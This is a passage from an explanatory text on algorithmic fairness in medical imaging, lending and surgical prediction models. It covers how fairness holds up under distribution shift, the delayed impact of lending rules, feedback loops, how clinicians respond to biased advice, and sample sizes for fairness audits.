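Some fairness criteria are more likely than others to still hold when a model moves to a new hospital. Suppose a model catches 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If 20% of a group is sick, 69% of the people it flags in that group have the disease. If the model moves to a hospital where only 5% of that group is sick, and the disease looks the same on an X-ray, its error rates stay the same but only 32% of the people it flags are sick. A change in disease rates alone therefore can't change the gap in error rates between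 groups if the model's threshold is fixed. Different scanners, different labels or a new threshold can change that gap. Yang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset.

### Which model to choose

Yang and colleagues also advise developers who have data from only one hospital to keep the models whose AUC is within 5% of the best, then pick the one that reveals least about demographics, even if another has a smaller error gap. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and grouping, this led to smaller error gaps on average. The evidence is weaker than their P-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ suggests, because they probably counted random resamples as new evidence, the same apparent mistake as in the CheXzero study.

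In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should not try to remove all demographic information. A model whose internal features contain nothing about a patient's group satisfies demographic parity, which conflicts with equal error rates when disease rates differ between groups.

One test used a Dutch dataset with an artificially widened difference in base rates. Removing information about group membership cut the gap in positive predictions from 30 points to 1 but raised the gap in error rates from 5 points to 31. A milder method, which hides group membership only among people with the same outcome, left an error gap of 3 points. On X-rays, both methods reduced the error gaps but worsened calibration.

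These results are compatible with Yang's. None of the methods removed all the demographic information, and Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier successes came from removing only the excess. They did not test their X-ray models at a new hospital, so they have not shown whether the milder method transfers better.

A hospital that finds a gap in error rates between groups may not need a new model. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. None ranked sick patients above healthy ones significantly better in one racial group than in another. But when all groups had the same threshold, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital (by a median of 12 points) and in 54 at the other (by a median of 6). Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the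 threshold for each group before retraining. They did not test a correction, and setting separate thresholds by race raises the legal and ethical problems described earlier.

A bias correction can also be unnecessary on new data, because the gap it was meant to narrow may not exist there. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) studied software that outlines the heart on MRI scans. Giving an under-represented group more weight in training narrowed the gap between groups on the original data but not on outside data, where the uncorrected model had no significant gap.

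### What a loan does to a credit score

A fairness rule can also change the people it is meant to protect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a lender whose loans raise borrowers' credit scores if they repay and lower them if they default. In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is *p*, the expected change is

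75*p* − 150(1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is above two-thirds. The lender in the earlier examples needs *p* to be above 80%. Borrowers between those two figures would gain from a loan that the lender doesn't want to make.

In the three-band example, a loan raises the borrower's score by an average of 52.5 points in the top band, but lowers it by an average of 15 in the middle band, where 60% repay, and 105 in the bottom band. The table shows the average change across all 100 members of group B.

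| Approved in group B | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Top band (20 people) | +10.5 |
| Top two bands (60 people) | +4.5 |
| Top two bands and half of the lowest (80 people) | −16.5 |

Suppose a law now requires equal approval rates. The lender's cheapest response depends on the size of group B. If B makes up more than a third of applicants, the lender cuts A's approval rate to 20%, and nothing changes for B. If B makes up less than a seventh, the lender keeps approving 80% of A and raises B's approval rate to 80%, which lowers B's average score. Between those sizes, the lender approves 60% of each group, and B gains less than it would have without the rule.

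The rule would help if more of the middle band repaid their loans. If 75% did, the average loan to this band would still lose the lender money but would raise the borrower's score by about 19 points. Approving the top two bands would then raise B's average score by 18 points instead of 10.5.

Liu and colleagues prove that these outcomes are possible in general, both for equal approval rates and for equal opportunity. As long as a default hurts the lender relatively more than the borrower, a lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. Equal opportunity is often safer than equal approval rates because it tends to require fewer extra loans, but in some cases the disadvantaged group gets fewer loans than it would get with no rule. Both rules look better if the lender underestimates that group's ability to repay, because it is then refusing people who would benefit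 from a loan.

They also simulated lending with American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times as much, neither rule lowered the average.

The credit scores are real, but the 75-point gain for repayment and the 150-point loss for default are assumptions, and a smaller penalty for default would make the fairness rules look better. The model covers only one round of lending and treats a refusal as harmless. It measures welfare by credit score, which leaves out the benefit of whatever the borrower bought with the loan. A family that would otherwise lose its home, for example, might reasonably accept a risk to its score.

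Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could instead choose the loans that most improve the group's scores without losing more than a set amount of profit. Later researchers have tried to build such aims into training. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lets the user limit the probability of returning a model with an unfair long-term effect. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), methods of this kind estimate the effect from what later happened to people. A lender therefore has to keep following its borrowers after making its decision.

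### Mistakes that correct themselves and mistakes that don't

A lender sees repayment only for the loans it makes, so it corrects some mistakes much faster than others. Suppose it approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 80%. If it estimates 90% for a group whose true rate is 70%, it lends to them, sees the defaults and lowers its estimate. If it estimates 70% for a group whose true rate is 85%, it refuses them all and gets no repayment data that would reveal the mistake.

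Small groups are more likely to get stuck this way. If a group's true repayment rate is 85% and the lender starts with records of 20 borrowers, there is a 17% chance that fewer than 80% of them repaid. With 200 borrowers, the chance is about 2%. Approving a few loans at random would help a group that the lender has stopped approving, but retraining every month would not.

In hospitals, successful treatment can bias the data used to retrain a model. Suppose a system warns that a patient will deteriorate, and a nurse acts in time to prevent it. The record then shows a high-risk patient who stayed well. If nurses respond faster to warnings about group A, a model retrained on these records may underestimate the risk to patients in A and stop warning about them.

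### When people follow the advice

An audit of the model alone cannot show how staff use it. Suppose a lender's model recommends refusing 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and loan officers overrule it for 20 applicants in A and 5 in B. The lender then refuses 80 applicants in A and 95 in B, even though the model recommended refusing the same number in each group.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested how people respond to biased advice. In a web experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a deliberately biased system recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system flagged a feature of the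 case without making a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

This is good evidence that the wording of advice matters, although people may behave differently in a real emergency. It doesn't show that people trust the same advice more for some groups, because the advice itself was biased. *Do as AI say* doesn't show this either, because it did not compare patient groups. It found that physicians often failed to reject inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether they thought it came from an AI system or a person.

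*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians on 364 images of 46 diseases. Unaided, the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary-care physicians 19%, and both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Advice from a system that the study describes as fair improved both groups' accuracy by more than 33%, but it widened the gap in primary-care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin. Equally good advice may help less where doctors find it harder to judge whether it is right. A hospital should therefore measure the accuracy of doctors' final diagnoses as well as the model's accuracy.

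### Ten years of surgical predictions

Many organisations update models whose overall performance declines, but this doesn't reliably keep the models fair. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used data on 2013 operations at US veterans' hospitals to train models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on about 1.6 million operations. Without updates, the accuracy gap between men and women grew for all three outcomes.

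The team also ran versions that it recalibrated whenever overall calibration worsened. For readmission, this brought the accuracy gap between men and women back to near its original size. For pneumonia, it did not change that gap or close a gap between Black and White patients that had emerged over the years.

The calibration gap between men and women in the original pneumonia model shrank only because its predictions for men got worse. Updating the model fixed the predictions for men, who had about nine in ten of the operations, and so left a larger gap than not updating it. The original model would therefore have looked better than the updated one to anyone monitoring only the gap.

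### A monitoring routine

For each decision, an organisation should record the model version, the inputs, the score and threshold, the person's group where the law allows, the system's advice, what staff did with it and what happened next. It should also record whether anyone looked for the outcome, so that it doesn't count an untested patient as healthy. The limits in this table are starting points, not established standards.

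| What to compare by group | How often | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals or alerts, average scores and missing inputs | Weekly in a hospital, monthly at a lender | A change of a fifth in any group |
| How often staff overrule the advice | Monthly | A gap of more than 5 points |
| Miss rates, false positive rates and calibration | Quarterly, using the last two years of data | A gap of more than 5 points, or any group's error rate above a fixed limit |
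| All of these, on local data | Before using a new site, device or model version | Failure to meet the original standard |

The check in the first row doesn't require outcome data, so it can reveal problems quickly. Davis and colleagues report that alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and its users temporarily switched it off. A lender may wait years to see which loans default, so it can also track missed payments in the first six months, though late payers often repay in full. A carmaker can have people mark every pedestrian in a random sample of footage, and repeat this when its cars enter a city with different weather or streets.

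Quarterly error rates are often too noisy to use alone. If a hospital sees 40 sick patients from each group in a quarter and misses about 20% of them, it can reliably detect only gaps of about 25 percentage points or more. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a sample-size formula like the one in the pedestrian test plan, except that it subtracts a tolerated gap from the difference between the miss rates before squaring.

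If a system misses 20% of sick patients in one group and 35% in another, each group must include 135 sick patients for an 80% chance of showing that there is any gap, and 304 for an 80% chance of showing that the gap exceeds 5 percentage points. At 40 sick patients per group each quarter, reaching 304 takes almost two years. If only 2% of patients have the disease, reaching 304 requires following 15,200 people in each group.

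Some groups are too small for a statistical test to show bias. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, it would refuse all four members of a small group by chance 6% of the time, so even that result would not be significant at the usual 5% threshold. If it refuses 80% of applicants, a group needs at least 14 members before refusing all of them would be significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) maps these limits so that auditors can see which groups need more data. For the smallest groups, reading individual cases is more useful than calculating a rate.

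Repeated checks raise false alarms, just as checks of many subgroups do. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twelve independent quarterly tests of a fair system have a 46% chance of producing at least one. An alarm should therefore start a review of the records rather than an automatic change to the model. Reviewers can look for a cause, such as a new scanner, and test whether the gap persists in new cases. If the confidence interval for the gap lies entirely above the tolerated level, the organisation should correct the system or restrict its use without waiting for more data.

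Few developers appear to set such limits. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that 11 compared results across groups of mothers and none had set a fairness threshold in advance. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists when to pause a tool among the unresolved problems. The answer depends partly on what would replace the tool. A hospital that switches off a skin-disease model relies on its doctors alone again, so it needs to know how much their own results differ between patient groups.
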